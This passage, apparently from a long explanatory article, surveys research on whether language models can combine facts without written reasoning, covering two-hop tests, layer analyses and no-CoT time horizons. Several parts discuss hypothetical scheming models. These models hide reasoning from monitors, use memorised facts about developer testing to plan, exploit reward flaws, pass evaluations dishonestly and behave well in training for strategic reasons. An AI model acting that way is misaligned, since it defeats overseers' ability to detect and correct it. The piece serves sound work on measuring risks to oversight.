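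They then taught these facts to existing models by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. For 450 of the chains, the examples included the single facts and the two-hop question, answered both with and without written steps, so the models could learn to combine facts silently. For the other 243 chains, the models saw only the single facts, each in a separate example, and were then tested on the two-hop questions. With 30 wordings of every question, the training set had 68,580 examples.

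All four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, learned the individual facts and did well on the test questions when they could write out the steps. They scored no better than chance when they had to answer without writing out the steps.

A model could answer wrongly and still give the correct city a higher probability than most other cities. To check for this partial success, Balesni and colleagues measured the loss on the correct city, which is higher when the model gives that city a lower probability. They did this for the two models whose weights are public, and compared the result with the loss on cities drawn at random from the test answers. The two losses were nearly identical throughout training, so by this measure the models hadn't combined the facts at all.

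The result changed when the facts appeared together. In one variation, each training example stated both facts in a row, first that Russ is married to Hay and then that Hay was born in Showing. Llama 3 8B then answered some of the two-hop questions correctly without writing out the intermediate step. But Balesni and colleagues note that such examples make "Russ" directly predictive of "Showing", so the model may have learned that pair without using Hay. In another variation, they put the facts in the prompt without further training, mixed with facts from ten other chains. The model again scored above zero, but attention could read both facts from the prompt, so the model didn't have to retrieve either from its weights.

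Balesni and colleagues also tested nine leading models on real facts. Without writing out steps, the models got no questions right in more than half of the categories, even though they knew the individual facts. The researchers suspected that the models succeeded in other categories because the facts had appeared together in pretraining.

The first version of the paper, from November 2024, concluded that language models lack a general ability to combine two facts silently, and called this the two-hop curse. It also argued that if models can't reason this way, AI agents may only be able to plan in writing, where people can oversee them. Deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well to hide goals its developers never intended, would then be less likely to end in a loss of control. This is close to the argument from the missing notes, but it is based on a controlled experiment instead of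 GPT-4's multiplication.

### Why the curse lost its name

In 2025, Balesni and colleagues published a revised version of their paper with a further experiment, in which only one of the two facts was invented. For example, they taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. The model had learned who created Scala in pretraining, but it had never seen the fictional person's name before, so it couldn't have memorised a link between that person and the answer.

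Across 17 sets of such facts, the model answered about 20 per cent of the two-hop questions correctly without writing out its reasoning. When asked for the facts directly, it recalled the invented ones almost perfectly but only about 65 per cent of the real ones. It therefore combined roughly three in ten of the pairs in which it knew both facts.

| How the model got the two facts | Two-hop answers without writing |
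|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training examples | At chance |
| Both invented, in the same training example | Above chance |
| Both invented, in the prompt | Above chance |
| One invented, one real fact from pretraining | About 20% correct |

This score is low, but it was enough to refute the claim that models generally can't combine facts silently. The group dropped "curse" from the title and now held that models can do this, although it was unclear how the ability changes with model size. They also warned that a model tested on real facts can appear to succeed because it has memorised pairs, while tests with invented facts can make a capable model fail because models don't normally learn that way.

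Later work supports the suspicion about fine-tuning. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, repeated the half-invented test with Llama 3 8B, which scored 17 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. Shi then changed the fine-tuning so that the model would represent the bridge entity as it does when reading the name in a sentence. The score rose to 49 per cent, compared with 67 per cent when the question named the real entity. Shi used no two-hop questions in training, so the model must already have been able to do the second lookup. Most of the original failure on this test therefore came from how the model had stored the new fact.

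Models can also fail to combine facts they learned in pretraining, so fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation. Karmim and colleagues trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models could give 97 per cent of the single facts but almost never a friend's date of birth. For some of the people, the group then added sentences to the pretraining text, each stating a fact about the person's friend without naming the friend. After further training on questions about some of these people, the best model correctly answered 78 per cent of two-hop questions about the rest of them. Its accuracy stayed at about 1 per cent for people who had appeared only in plain biographies.

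Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model can combine facts about a person only if that person appeared in statements combining such facts during pretraining. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) reports a similar restriction in experiments with invented facts, where models succeeded only when each fact had already appeared in the right position in some two-hop question.

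Taken as a general rule, this conflicts with the half-invented test, since the fictional fans of Scala had never appeared in a combined statement either. But the models of Karmim and colleagues were smaller, with at most 774 million parameters, about a tenth as many as Llama 3 8B. Scala also appears in many contexts in ordinary text, whereas each invented friend appeared in very few. Size alone is not enough, though. According to *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models with 8 billion parameters barely beat guessing on a very simple two-hop question after pretraining on a trillion tokens, even with the facts in the prompt. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) attributes part of the problem to upper layers that never learn to do the second lookup.

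### Recent models on real facts

The models in these experiments are small or old by 2026 standards. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tested newer ones on real facts, combined so oddly that nobody is likely to have written the combinations down. For example, he asked which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. In other questions, he used a number to specify a year and asked who won a certain award that year. The Johansson question has the same form, except that the year determines a host country.

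Greenblatt chose the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5 per cent. He also checked that missing facts would not explain low scores. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered 99.7 per cent of questions about single facts and, when it could reason in writing, 96.8 per cent of the full questions. Results without written reasoning were much lower, but far above those of older models.

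| Model | Two-hop questions | Three-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro got their scores with the help of filler tokens, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300 placed after the question. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro got 46 per cent of two-hop and 18 per cent of three-hop questions right, and Claude Opus 4 got 17 and 5 per cent.

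Almost all of these questions have a number or a year as the bridge entity, the kind GPT-4o had failed on in SOCRATES. The questions differ too much from those in SOCRATES for a direct comparison, but the progress since GPT-4 clearly extends beyond easy cases such as countries. It has also been uneven, with Claude Opus 4.5 doing worse than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.

The Gemini scores are somewhat less certain because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's reply, allowed at most 20 tokens, and counted an answer as wrong if the model returned any reasoning with it. He estimated that there was a little under a 10 per cent chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the scores.

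No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions, a sharper drop than the earlier scores would suggest. A two-hop question requires one successful connection between facts, a three-hop question two, and a four-hop question three. If Gemini 3 Pro made each connection 60 per cent of the time, it would get 36 per cent of three-hop questions right, close to the actual 34, and about 22 per cent of four-hop questions. The model may run out of layers before the last lookup, although the four-hop questions could also be harder in other ways.

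Two further experiments help separate the length of the chain from other difficulties. In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao proposed testing whether models could, by 2026, add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died, without writing anything before the answer. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both got this right in all 128 attempts. The sum needs two facts, but the model can look them up in parallel. On a larger set of such sums, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 86 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro 89 per cent.

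Greenblatt then asked for the element whose atomic number equals the sum of two such facts. This adds a lookup that can't begin until the sum is ready. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell to 7 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro's to 36 per cent. Since Claude Opus 4.5 could recall nearly all the single facts, the extra serial step most likely caused its drop.

In the other experiment, Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 tables in the prompt that listed every fact it might need, so it didn't have to recall any from memory. When he repeated the question and the tables, the model followed chains of two and three links perfectly and got more than 75 per cent of the four-link chains right. This fits the theoretical difference between facts in the prompt and facts in the weights. A model that can follow four links when the facts are in the prompt may manage only two or three from memory.

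Scores have continued to rise in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is much better than its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at answering multi-hop questions without written reasoning. Sol did badly on every problem in a set chosen to show the difference, while Astra did well on some, moderately on others and badly on the rest. Because the problems were hand-picked, this comparison can't provide an average score, but it shows that results for 2025 models already understate what a forward pass can do.

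### What the scores say about planning

A low score on a two-hop test is weak evidence that the network has too few layers. Llama 3 8B scored 17 per cent on the half-invented test in one case and 49 per cent in another, with the same number of layers both times. Greater depth also doesn't seem to explain much of the recent progress, since OpenAI's current models are at most about twice as deep as GPT-4. Training and the way a model stores its facts probably matter more. A failure therefore shows only that a particular model failed after learning the facts in a particular way, and later models may succeed.

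High scores support a firmer conclusion, provided that the test rules out guesses and memorised pairs. They show that a forward pass can perform at least two dependent lookups, and three in some cases. This is a minimum, because a better-trained network of the same depth might manage more. High scores also refute the simplest version of the claim that a single pass has too few steps, namely that a model can't use one silent result to obtain another.

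The Johansson question specifies the steps, which are to find her birth year and then find the host of the Games. To plan, a model also has to work out which facts matter, think of possible actions and compare where they lead. A model could be excellent at two-hop questions and still be unable to do any of this in a single pass.

In another respect, the test is harder than planning would be. Testers choose unrelated facts and throw out every question that a model could answer from a memorised pair, whereas a scheming model could use memorised pairs in its plans. For example, documents about AI safety often state in one place that developers test their models and that they retrain a model that misbehaves. A model that had memorised this connection could use it in a plan without working it out.

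Balesni and colleagues raise a similar concern in their revised paper. Their examples of dangerous reasoning are finding flaws in a training reward to exploit and working out how an evaluation operates to pass it dishonestly. The facts needed for such reasoning might be in the prompt, or much more prominent in the weights than trivia about birth years. They suggest testing whether AI agents can complete whole harmful tasks without written reasoning, which would measure the danger more directly than questions about celebrities.

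## Finding out why the second fact is missed

When a model has learned two facts but can't combine them, researchers can look for where in its layers the computation fails. If too few layers remain for the second lookup, any transformer of similar depth should have the same problem. But if the upper layers only lack a fact that training could have stored there, a later model may succeed without being deeper.

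### Following a question through the layers

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied how six open models with 32 to 80 layers complete prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. The two most important positions in the prompt are "Imagine", where the network has enough context to identify the performer, and "is", the last position, where it has to produce the answer.

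To find out what the vector at one of these positions represents, they used a method called Patchscopes. They copied the vector into a separate run of the same model, where the prompt was a list of short descriptions ("Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East" and so on) that ended in an x. The copied vector replaced the one for x. If the model then wrote about John Lennon, the vector must have carried information about him. They repeated this for every layer and noted the first one at which each name came out. These are the averages for prompts that the models answered correctly:

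| Model | Number of layers | Bridge entity first appears at | Answer first appears at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | Layer 8.9 | Layer 13.5 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | Layer 5.0 | Layer 13.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | Layer 7.7 | Layer 16.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | Layer 27.1 | Layer 30.7 |

In all six models, the bridge entity appeared at the earlier position, "Imagine", before the answer appeared at the last position, "is". Attention has to carry information from the first position to the second between these two events. Biran and colleagues detected this transfer in 78 to 97 per cent of the correctly answered prompts, mostly in the middle layers. In one check, they blocked attention between the two positions for seven layers in a row and looked at whether the answer changed.

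Patchscopes found the bridge entity at the earlier position in only 46 to 75 per cent of the correct cases. The method can miss information that is there, but some of the remaining correct answers may have come from memorised pairs. The group had dropped prompts that a model could complete without the song title or without the word "performer", but this screening is looser than the search through billions of documents behind SOCRATES.

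### Moving activations back down

Biran and colleagues suspected that many failures happen because the bridge entity appears too late, at layers that no longer store the second fact. In Llama 3 8B, it appeared at layer 11.9 on average when the model knew both facts but answered the combined question incorrectly, three layers later than in the successful cases. In Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, however, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in the failures.

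They tested the idea with what they call back-patching. They ran a prompt that the model had got wrong, copied the vector from a higher layer, then ran the prompt again with the copy inserted at the same position in a lower layer. A vector that already represented Lennon could then pass through the lower layers, which might store who his spouse was. For 32 to 66 per cent of the failed prompts, depending on the model and the position, some choice of layers produced the right answer.

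Those figures are generous, because the researchers tried many pairs of layers and counted a success if any pair worked. A 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs of a higher and a lower layer, so luck may explain some of the recoveries. Using the method to answer new questions would require knowing which pair to choose.

Back-patching also gives the bridge entity access to the facts in the lower layers and gives the computation more layers to run through, so a recovered answer isn't enough to tell which of the two was missing. Biran and colleagues mention both possibilities. The timing makes lack of access to the facts more likely, at least in Llama 3 8B, where a bridge entity that appears at layer 12 still has 20 layers ahead of it.

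### When the answer appears before the bridge

The order is less consistent for longer chains. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four hops from MQuAKE, a public test set, using Llama 3 8B and an older model, GPT-J-6B. In two-hop questions, the bridge entity appeared before the answer, as expected. In Llama 3 8B, it appeared at layer 4.6 on average and the answer at layer 10.1. With four hops, however, the final answer appeared at layer 4.2, before even the first bridge entity, at 5.6. These layer numbers are not directly comparable with those of Biran and colleagues, who used different questions.

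If the final answer appears in a network before the first link in the chain, the network can't have reached it by following the chain. Liu and colleagues propose that the lower layers recall many things associated with the words of the question, including plausible final answers, and that attention in the upper layers then selects among them. In GPT-J, disturbing the lower layers at the end of the question harmed the answer more than disturbing them at the name the question starts from. In Llama 3 8B, a stronger model, the end of the question mattered much less. Weaker models may therefore rely more on such associations.

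This finding may reflect the questions more than how networks follow chains. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 275 of the 672 four-hop questions (41 per cent) for which it knew every fact. Yet on Greenblatt's four-hop questions, which are hard to guess, even the best models of 2025 did little better than chance. This is probably because many MQuAKE questions can be answered by association. For instance, a question that asks for a country's capital has only about two hundred possible answers, and a few words in it may suggest the right region. A correct answer to a long question is therefore poor evidence that the model followed the chain, but the layer-by-layer account of two-hop questions still holds.

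### Facts that the upper layers never learn

To tell whether a network fails because it lacks a fact or because it lacks layers, researchers need to control what it learns. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts about 2,000 entities, with 20 facts for each. The network saw 95 per cent of the facts (the practised facts) both on their own and in two-hop training examples. It saw the other 5 per cent (the isolated facts) only on their own.

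The network eventually answered new two-hop questions about practised facts almost perfectly, but its accuracy on questions that combined two isolated facts stayed at zero, even after 2 million training steps.

Wang and colleagues traced the computation and found that the lower layers had looked up the bridge entity by layer 5, and the upper layers looked up the second fact. Their example is the question of when Barack's wife was born. The lower layers retrieve Michelle, and the upper layers must then retrieve her birth year, 1964. If her birth year appeared in training only as a standalone fact, the lower layers can retrieve it unaided, so training puts no pressure on the network to store a second copy in the upper layers.

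A separate network trained to compare two entities, for example by age, did not have this problem, even with facts it had never used in a comparison. The two ages don't depend on each other, so the network can look up both in the same layers and doesn't need a second copy of the facts.

In August 2026, *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* repeated the experiment on combining facts and also mixed the two groups:

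| First fact | Second fact | Result on new two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Perfect after long training |
| Isolated | Practised | Partial success, later in training |
| Practised | Isolated | Near chance |
| Isolated | Isolated | Near chance |

Two-step reasoning fails only when the second fact is isolated. This fits the experiments by Balesni and colleagues, in which Llama 3 8B could sometimes use a real fact from pretraining as the second step, but not an invented one.

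The study links success to how consistently the network represents an entity across contexts. Several facts can lead to the same bridge entity. For example, Michelle is both Barack's wife and Malia's mother. The researchers replaced the layer 5 vector produced by one such fact with the vector produced by another. Early in training, this usually ruined the answer, so the network must have represented the same entity differently depending on which fact led to it. Later in training, the swaps began to leave the answer intact, and accuracy on new questions rose at the same time.

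The failures have to do with which layers look up facts. When the network recalls a single fact, it has found the answer by layer 5, and the upper layers only need to convert it into an output. A simple linear formula could predict the final vector almost perfectly from the one at layer 5. The formula did much worse on two-hop questions, where the upper layers have to look up the second fact. The researchers then trained the upper layers further on the isolated facts, supplied as internal vectors instead of tokens. This substantially improved both kinds of question that the network had failed, without any new two-hop examples. Sending the activations through the same layers twice also helped.

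A simpler change, to the training data alone, can also work. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) kept an ordinary eight-layer transformer and added a second copy of each single fact to its training data, with a meaningless placeholder token in front. The placeholder moved the fact to the position that a second fact occupies in a two-hop question. The network then learned to combine isolated facts, and the gap closed completely.

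The result depended on three parts of the data. The network could combine isolated facts only if the practised facts also appeared in the new format. When only some of the isolated facts appeared in that format, the improvement was partial. Without any two-hop examples, the network never learned to combine facts of either kind.

Venuto and Venuto used short strings of symbols in which the second fact is always in the same position. Its position varies more in ordinary sentences, so the change may not work on them. But the network had eight layers both before and after the change, so a lack of depth cannot have caused the original failure.

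### Late generalisation

Even for practised facts, the skill took a long time to appear. Wang and colleagues' network reached over 99 per cent accuracy on its training examples after about 14,000 steps, but up to then it had never got more than 9.2 per cent of new two-hop questions right. They kept training it on the same data, and its accuracy on new questions approached 100 per cent after about 50 times as many steps. This delayed jump in accuracy, long after a network has fitted its training data, is called grokking.

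Wang and colleagues explain the delay by how much the network has to store. The training data contained 40,000 single facts and 273,600 two-hop examples. A network that memorises everything has to store about 314,000 items, while one that does both lookups needs at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items. Memorising is quicker to learn, but training included weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights and in the long run favours the solution that stores less. As expected under this explanation, stronger weight decay made the jump happen earlier.

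The delay also depended on how often the training data combined facts. The figures above come from a run with 7.2 two-hop examples for every practised fact. With 18 examples per fact, the network reached 96.7 per cent on new questions before it had finished fitting its training data. Adding more entities and facts at the same ratio did not have this effect.

Pretraining text is probably closer to the slow end. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning in language models, reports that natural text often links too few facts to trigger the change, although developers can add synthetic statements that combine them. It also describes evidence that generalisation arrives at different times in different subjects during large-scale pretraining.

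A model in pretraining may therefore combine facts in one subject long before it can do so in another. For a potential schemer, the relevant subject is how developers train, test and deploy models. If people often write about the consequences of those practices, a model may learn to use facts about them as second steps before it can use facts such as birth years that way. A low average score on trivia would not show whether the model can already combine facts about training, testing and deployment.

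### What longer chains cost

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) tested how much harder this reasoning becomes to learn as the chain of facts gets longer. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style transformer on invented facts about 500 people, linked by 20 relations such as "instructor" and "teacher". They then asked it questions that combined two, three or four relations, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?"

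With 20,000 two-hop questions in its training data, the network answered new ones almost perfectly. It needed 10 times as many questions to learn three hops and 100 times as many to learn four. In a smaller world of 250 people and 10 relations, the factors were 5 and 20.

The main reason is the number of possible combinations. Twenty relations make 400 ordered pairs but 160,000 ordered sets of four. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two places, the network learned four-hop questions from the original 20,000 examples, although the chains were just as long. After training on half of all possible two-hop questions, a quarter of the three-hop questions and an eighth of the four-hop questions, the network answered the rest correctly.

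The order of training also mattered. If the network learned two-hop questions first, then three-hop and then four-hop, it needed only 5 times the original number of examples for four hops, instead of 100. Mixing questions of all lengths from the start helped only modestly. Ordinary pretraining is more like the mixture, because it doesn't sort its text by the number of reasoning steps.

Longer chains also required more layers. Inside the trained network, the first bridge entity mattered most in layer 1, the second in layers 2 and 3, and later ones in higher layers. In a preliminary test on the smaller world, Yao and colleagues varied the number of layers and gave each network as much data as the 12-layer version had needed.

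| Chain | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| Three hops | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| Four hops | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

Each further hop took about one more layer. A large language model stores far more facts and uses its layers for many other things, so each lookup probably takes it several layers. Even at that rate, a model with dozens of layers has room for more than two lookups.

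Yao and colleagues also proved a lower bound on depth:

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

Here L is the number of layers, k the number of hops, p the number of bits per number, d the length of the activation vectors and H the number of attention heads per layer. The proof relies on the word order of the question, in which all the relations come before the name. Whatever the network computes before it reaches "Jennifer" can't depend on that name. From then on, it can get information about the relations only through attention to earlier positions. In each layer, each head can bring one vector, or pd bits, into each of the last four positions, for a total of 4LpdH bits. Those bits have to identify the combined relation. For some sets of relations, the number of different combinations grows so fast with k that identifying one takes more than k/2 bits, so 4LpdH must be greater than k/2, which gives the bound.

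The bound shows that depth must grow in proportion to the length of the chain if everything else stays fixed, but it is far too weak to limit a real model. For GPT-2, with 12 heads, vectors of 768 numbers and 16 bits per number, 8pdH is about 1.2 million, so the formula doesn't require a second layer until the chain has more than a million hops. The proof also assumes that the name in the question does not affect where the network attends, and it is not known whether the result holds without that assumption.

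### Birth years and base models

The networks trained from scratch saw thousands of two-hop examples, whereas a base model has to learn the skill from ordinary text. In *Physics of Language Models*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu reports how well 64 base models learned it. He pretrained the models, which had 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of filtered web text. Sixteen were transformers, and the others used attention-like mechanisms with fixed-size memory.

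His two-hop test puts all the facts in the prompt. It gives three people's birth years, such as "Ann was born in 1987". Three more statements each match a new person with one of those three people, for example "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". The model then has to complete "Bob was born in the year of". A model that picks one of the three years at random scores 33.3 per cent.

No model reliably beat that figure. The 8B transformers came closest, with about 50 per cent, the score expected from solving a quarter of the questions and guessing the rest. Most of this advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu spread 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text between the statements. The other models scored within five points of guessing even without the extra text. Adding three worked examples to the prompt made no noticeable difference.

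The models could find the facts. When a similar prompt stated the birth year directly, every model scored at least 99 per cent without background text, and the transformers still did so with 500 background tokens. The order of the statements should also have helped, because Ann's birth year comes before the sentence about Bob. A transformer can look it up while reading that sentence and have Bob's year before it reaches the question.

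A lack of depth probably doesn't explain the failure here either. The 8B transformers have 32 layers, and the small networks of Yao and colleagues needed only three to combine two facts from memory. The tasks differ, but 32 layers are more than enough for two lookups. These models had not learned to use those layers reliably from pretraining on a trillion tokens.

Frontier base models would not necessarily score near chance as well. The skill was just beginning to show in Allen-Zhu's largest runs, and he expects that larger models trained on more data may well learn it. His 8B models were lightly trained by commercial standards, since Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 times as many tokens. The test also covers only the skill of combining facts in a prompt. OLMo 7B, another small model, however, learned during pretraining to answer a dozen two-hop questions from memory.

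Fully trained frontier models do much better on two-hop questions, as Greenblatt's results for Gemini 3 Pro show, but we can't tell from these scores how much of that ability they had at the end of pretraining. Allen-Zhu argues that later training mostly sharpens skills the base model already has, and that adding a missing one can take about as long as pretraining. If he is right, the base models behind today's frontier systems could probably already combine two facts. This inference is uncertain because some developers now add reasoning examples late in pretraining, or follow pretraining with very long reinforcement learning, which can extend a model's abilities.

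Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts unseen text, isn't enough on its own to show why a model misses the second fact. All of Allen-Zhu's 8B models with fixed-size memory had lower perplexity on Wikipedia text than his standard transformer, but they were worse at finding a birth year among 500 unrelated tokens. A developer who wants to know what a frontier model can combine during pretraining without writing out intermediate steps would have to pause the run and ask it two-hop questions, including some about its own training.

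## Measuring the longest task a model can do without writing

Two-hop questions test one narrow skill, and it is hard to tell how much of a plan a model could work out silently from a score of 60 per cent. Researchers also use a broader measure, the no-CoT time horizon. This is how long a person takes to do tasks that a model gets right half the time when it must answer immediately, without a chain of thought (CoT).

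METR developed the method to measure how long a software task AI agents can complete when they can write as much as they like. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, a figure discussed in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast episode with one of the method's inventors. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that the same model had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes on mathematics problems it had to answer immediately. The ratio between the two figures is about 80, but it is only a rough guide to how much writing helps, because one figure is for software and the other is for mathematics.

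### From right and wrong answers to minutes

The first step is to collect tasks that take people anywhere from a few seconds to an hour or more. The time assigned to each task is ideally the average for several people who solved it under the same conditions. If nobody has timed a task, someone has to estimate how long it would take a person.

The researchers then make the model answer immediately. They can tell it to give only the answer, restrict the format of its reply, or write the beginning of the reply themselves. If a commercial model reasons anyway, they have to exclude the model or count those answers as wrong.

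This produces a list of tasks, each with a human time and a success or failure. A computer fits a logistic curve to the list, which falls from nearly 100 per cent for very short tasks to nearly zero for very long ones:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(s × log₂(t/h)))

Here P(t) is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person t minutes, s is how steeply that chance falls with each doubling of task length, and h is the horizon. The fitted h and s are the values that make the observed successes and failures most probable. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero, so P(t) is one half.

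Suppose the fit gives a horizon of 4 minutes and a slope of 0.7. A 16-minute task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the exponent is 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. Since e^1.4 is about 4.06, the chance of success is 1/(1 + 4.06), or about 20 per cent.

| Time a person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 80% |
| 2 minutes | 67% |
| 4 minutes | 50% |
| 8 minutes | 33% |
| 16 minutes | 20% |
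| 64 minutes | 6% |

A model with a 4-minute horizon fails one in five tasks that take a person a minute, and occasionally succeeds at one that takes an hour. For uses that require it to be right 80 per cent of the time, its horizon is one minute.

Because the slope is so gentle, small errors in the scores change the estimated horizon a lot. Near the middle of the curve, each doubling of task length lowers the success rate by about 17 percentage points. If the model's scores are 17 points too high at every task length, perhaps because some of the questions were in its training data, its estimated horizon roughly doubles.

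### The June 2026 estimates

Greenblatt's estimate covers only mathematics. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, he reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45 per cent of a set of relatively easy competition problems when it had to answer immediately. A model might do much better or worse in subjects where it has had less practice at short, exact answers.

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, June 2026) extended the method to more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks. The benchmarks cover mathematics, coding, general knowledge, the use of software tools, and safety-relevant skills such as hiding messages in ordinary text and reasoning about scheming. The 14 models tested range from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026).

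The researchers measured the difficulty of each question in two ways. One was the time a person needs to answer it with a calculator, pencil and paper but no help from a language model. The other was the number of tokens that o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, needs to write before it gets the answer. o3-mini attempted each question eight times, and the researchers used the length of its shortest successful chain of thought. They left a question out of this second measure if o3-mini never answered it correctly.

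| Measure of difficulty | GPT-5.5's horizon | Doubling time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human time | About 3 minutes | 373 days | 167 to 691 days |
| Tokens written by o3-mini | About 1,500 tokens | 437 days | 341 to 571 days |

By comparison, METR's horizon for software tasks with written reasoning has doubled about every 182 days. The two trends were similar until GPT-4 and then separated. Ward and colleagues attribute the separation to models improving more at written reasoning than at reasoning within a forward pass.

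The confidence intervals come from repeating the whole calculation 10,000 times, each time with a new random sample of benchmarks, questions and answers. For the human-time measure, each repetition also varied the human times to allow for errors in them. The doubling time was fairly stable when the data changed. It ranged from 246 to 387 days across subjects, and no single model was responsible for the trend. Using only questions with measured human times gave a doubling time of 349 days, but with a wider interval of 166 to 1,883 days.

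The horizons of individual models are also very uncertain. For recent frontier models, the plausible range is from roughly 20 seconds to an hour. The evidence that horizons have grown since 2019 is therefore much stronger than the evidence that GPT-5.5's horizon is three minutes rather than, say, one or ten.

If the median trend continues, the horizon will reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. Ward and colleagues think three minutes might be enough for a single decision, such as whether to comply with an instruction or whether a scenario looks like a test. They doubt it is enough for complex, long-term reasoning about power, such as deciding to behave well in training for strategic reasons. They expect that a model with 25 minutes could do much more to subvert its developers.

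### Human minutes and serial steps

These judgements assume that the longer a task takes a person, the more reasoning it requires from the network. But a task can take a person a long time for several reasons, and a long series of dependent steps is only one of them.

A person may need an hour, for example, to read a long record of an AI agent's work and decide whether the agent did something harmful. A transformer processes the whole record in parallel and may then need only a few more steps to decide. In the June study's main analysis, which uses only questions with short answers, all the questions that take people more than half an hour come from a single benchmark of roughly this kind. Claude Opus 4.7 does well on tasks that take people less than a minute and on those that take about an hour, but badly on those that take about five minutes. If human time measured difficulty for the network,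 its success rate would fall steadily as tasks got longer.

The problem affects the upper end of the curve more than the estimate of three minutes. Tasks near the 50 per cent point have the most influence on where a logistic curve crosses it, and most of those tasks take people between one and three minutes. The group also left out one benchmark at a time, and the doubling time did not change materially. But the benchmarks provide little evidence about a horizon of 25 minutes, because so few of the short-answer questions take people that long.

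When Ward and colleagues added longer tasks, in which the model writes code or uses tools over many turns, the newest models' horizons rose. But in these tasks the model reads its own earlier output, so it is no longer limited to one forward pass. Even when it isn't allowed to write explanations, it can put reasoning into comments or unnecessary lines of code. So the short-answer questions are a better test of latent reasoning, although a short answer can still take several tokens, and therefore several passes.

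Counting o3-mini's tokens avoids the differences between human and machine reading, but tokens aren't serial steps either. o3-mini runs a new forward pass for every token, so GPT-5.5 can't be repeating the same reasoning step by step when it answers such a question immediately. It must be doing some of the steps in parallel, recalling results that o3-mini works out, or skipping text that o3-mini didn't need to write. The 1,500 tokens measure how much written reasoning GPT-5.5 can do without, which may be far more than the reasoning it does silently.

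Recall is a particular concern because a person might spend five minutes deriving a formula that the model has memorised, and the model would then get credit for five minutes of reasoning. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions test factual recall, but they think the overall figure still tracks reasoning well because many of the others depend heavily on reasoning. The two-hop tests control for memorised answers much more strictly but cover a much narrower range of tasks.

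Many of the human times are also estimates. For some benchmarks, the group had existing measurements or ran small trials of their own. For the rest, they showed Claude Opus 4.7 examples of measured times and asked it how long a person would take. If Claude's estimates are all twice as long as they should be, every horizon is also twice as long, but the doubling time stays the same. If Claude overestimates long tasks more than short ones, horizons will appear to grow faster than they do.

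Models with horizons of minutes can still fail at tasks that need only a little serial work. One user reported that GPT-5.5 can't reliably count down from a number below 100 while replacing every multiple of seven with a fixed piece of text. After writing "50" and then the replacement for 49, the model has to work out that the next number is 48, check whether seven divides it, and choose what to write. Each step depends on the one before, and a person who knows the seven times table can do all three in a few seconds.

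With a three-minute horizon and the slope of 0.7 from the worked example, the curve predicts a success rate of about 98 per cent on a three-second task. At that rate, a model that makes 98 such decisions in a row would complete the countdown only about one time in five. The failure is therefore less surprising than it looks, if the model gets most of the numbers right. The near-chance scores on Greenblatt's four-hop questions are stronger evidence, since someone who knew the facts could answer in well under a minute.

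Other errors make the estimates too low. Ward and colleagues regard their estimates as a lower bound on opaque reasoning, partly because reasoning models rarely have to answer immediately in ordinary use and may do badly when forced to. Better prompts might bring out more ability. A model could also learn to hide reasoning in harmless-looking output, which a test that allows no such output would miss.

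A model with a three-minute horizon can do some tasks without writing that take a person far longer, but it fails at others that take a person seconds. The horizon could therefore underestimate the danger of a plan built from familiar ideas and overestimate the danger of a plan that needs a long series of new deductions.

### Perplexity and latent reasoning

Most of the models tested were fully trained, whereas the argument from the missing notes is about models still in pretraining. Perplexity helps connect the two because developers measure it on the base model, before any further training.

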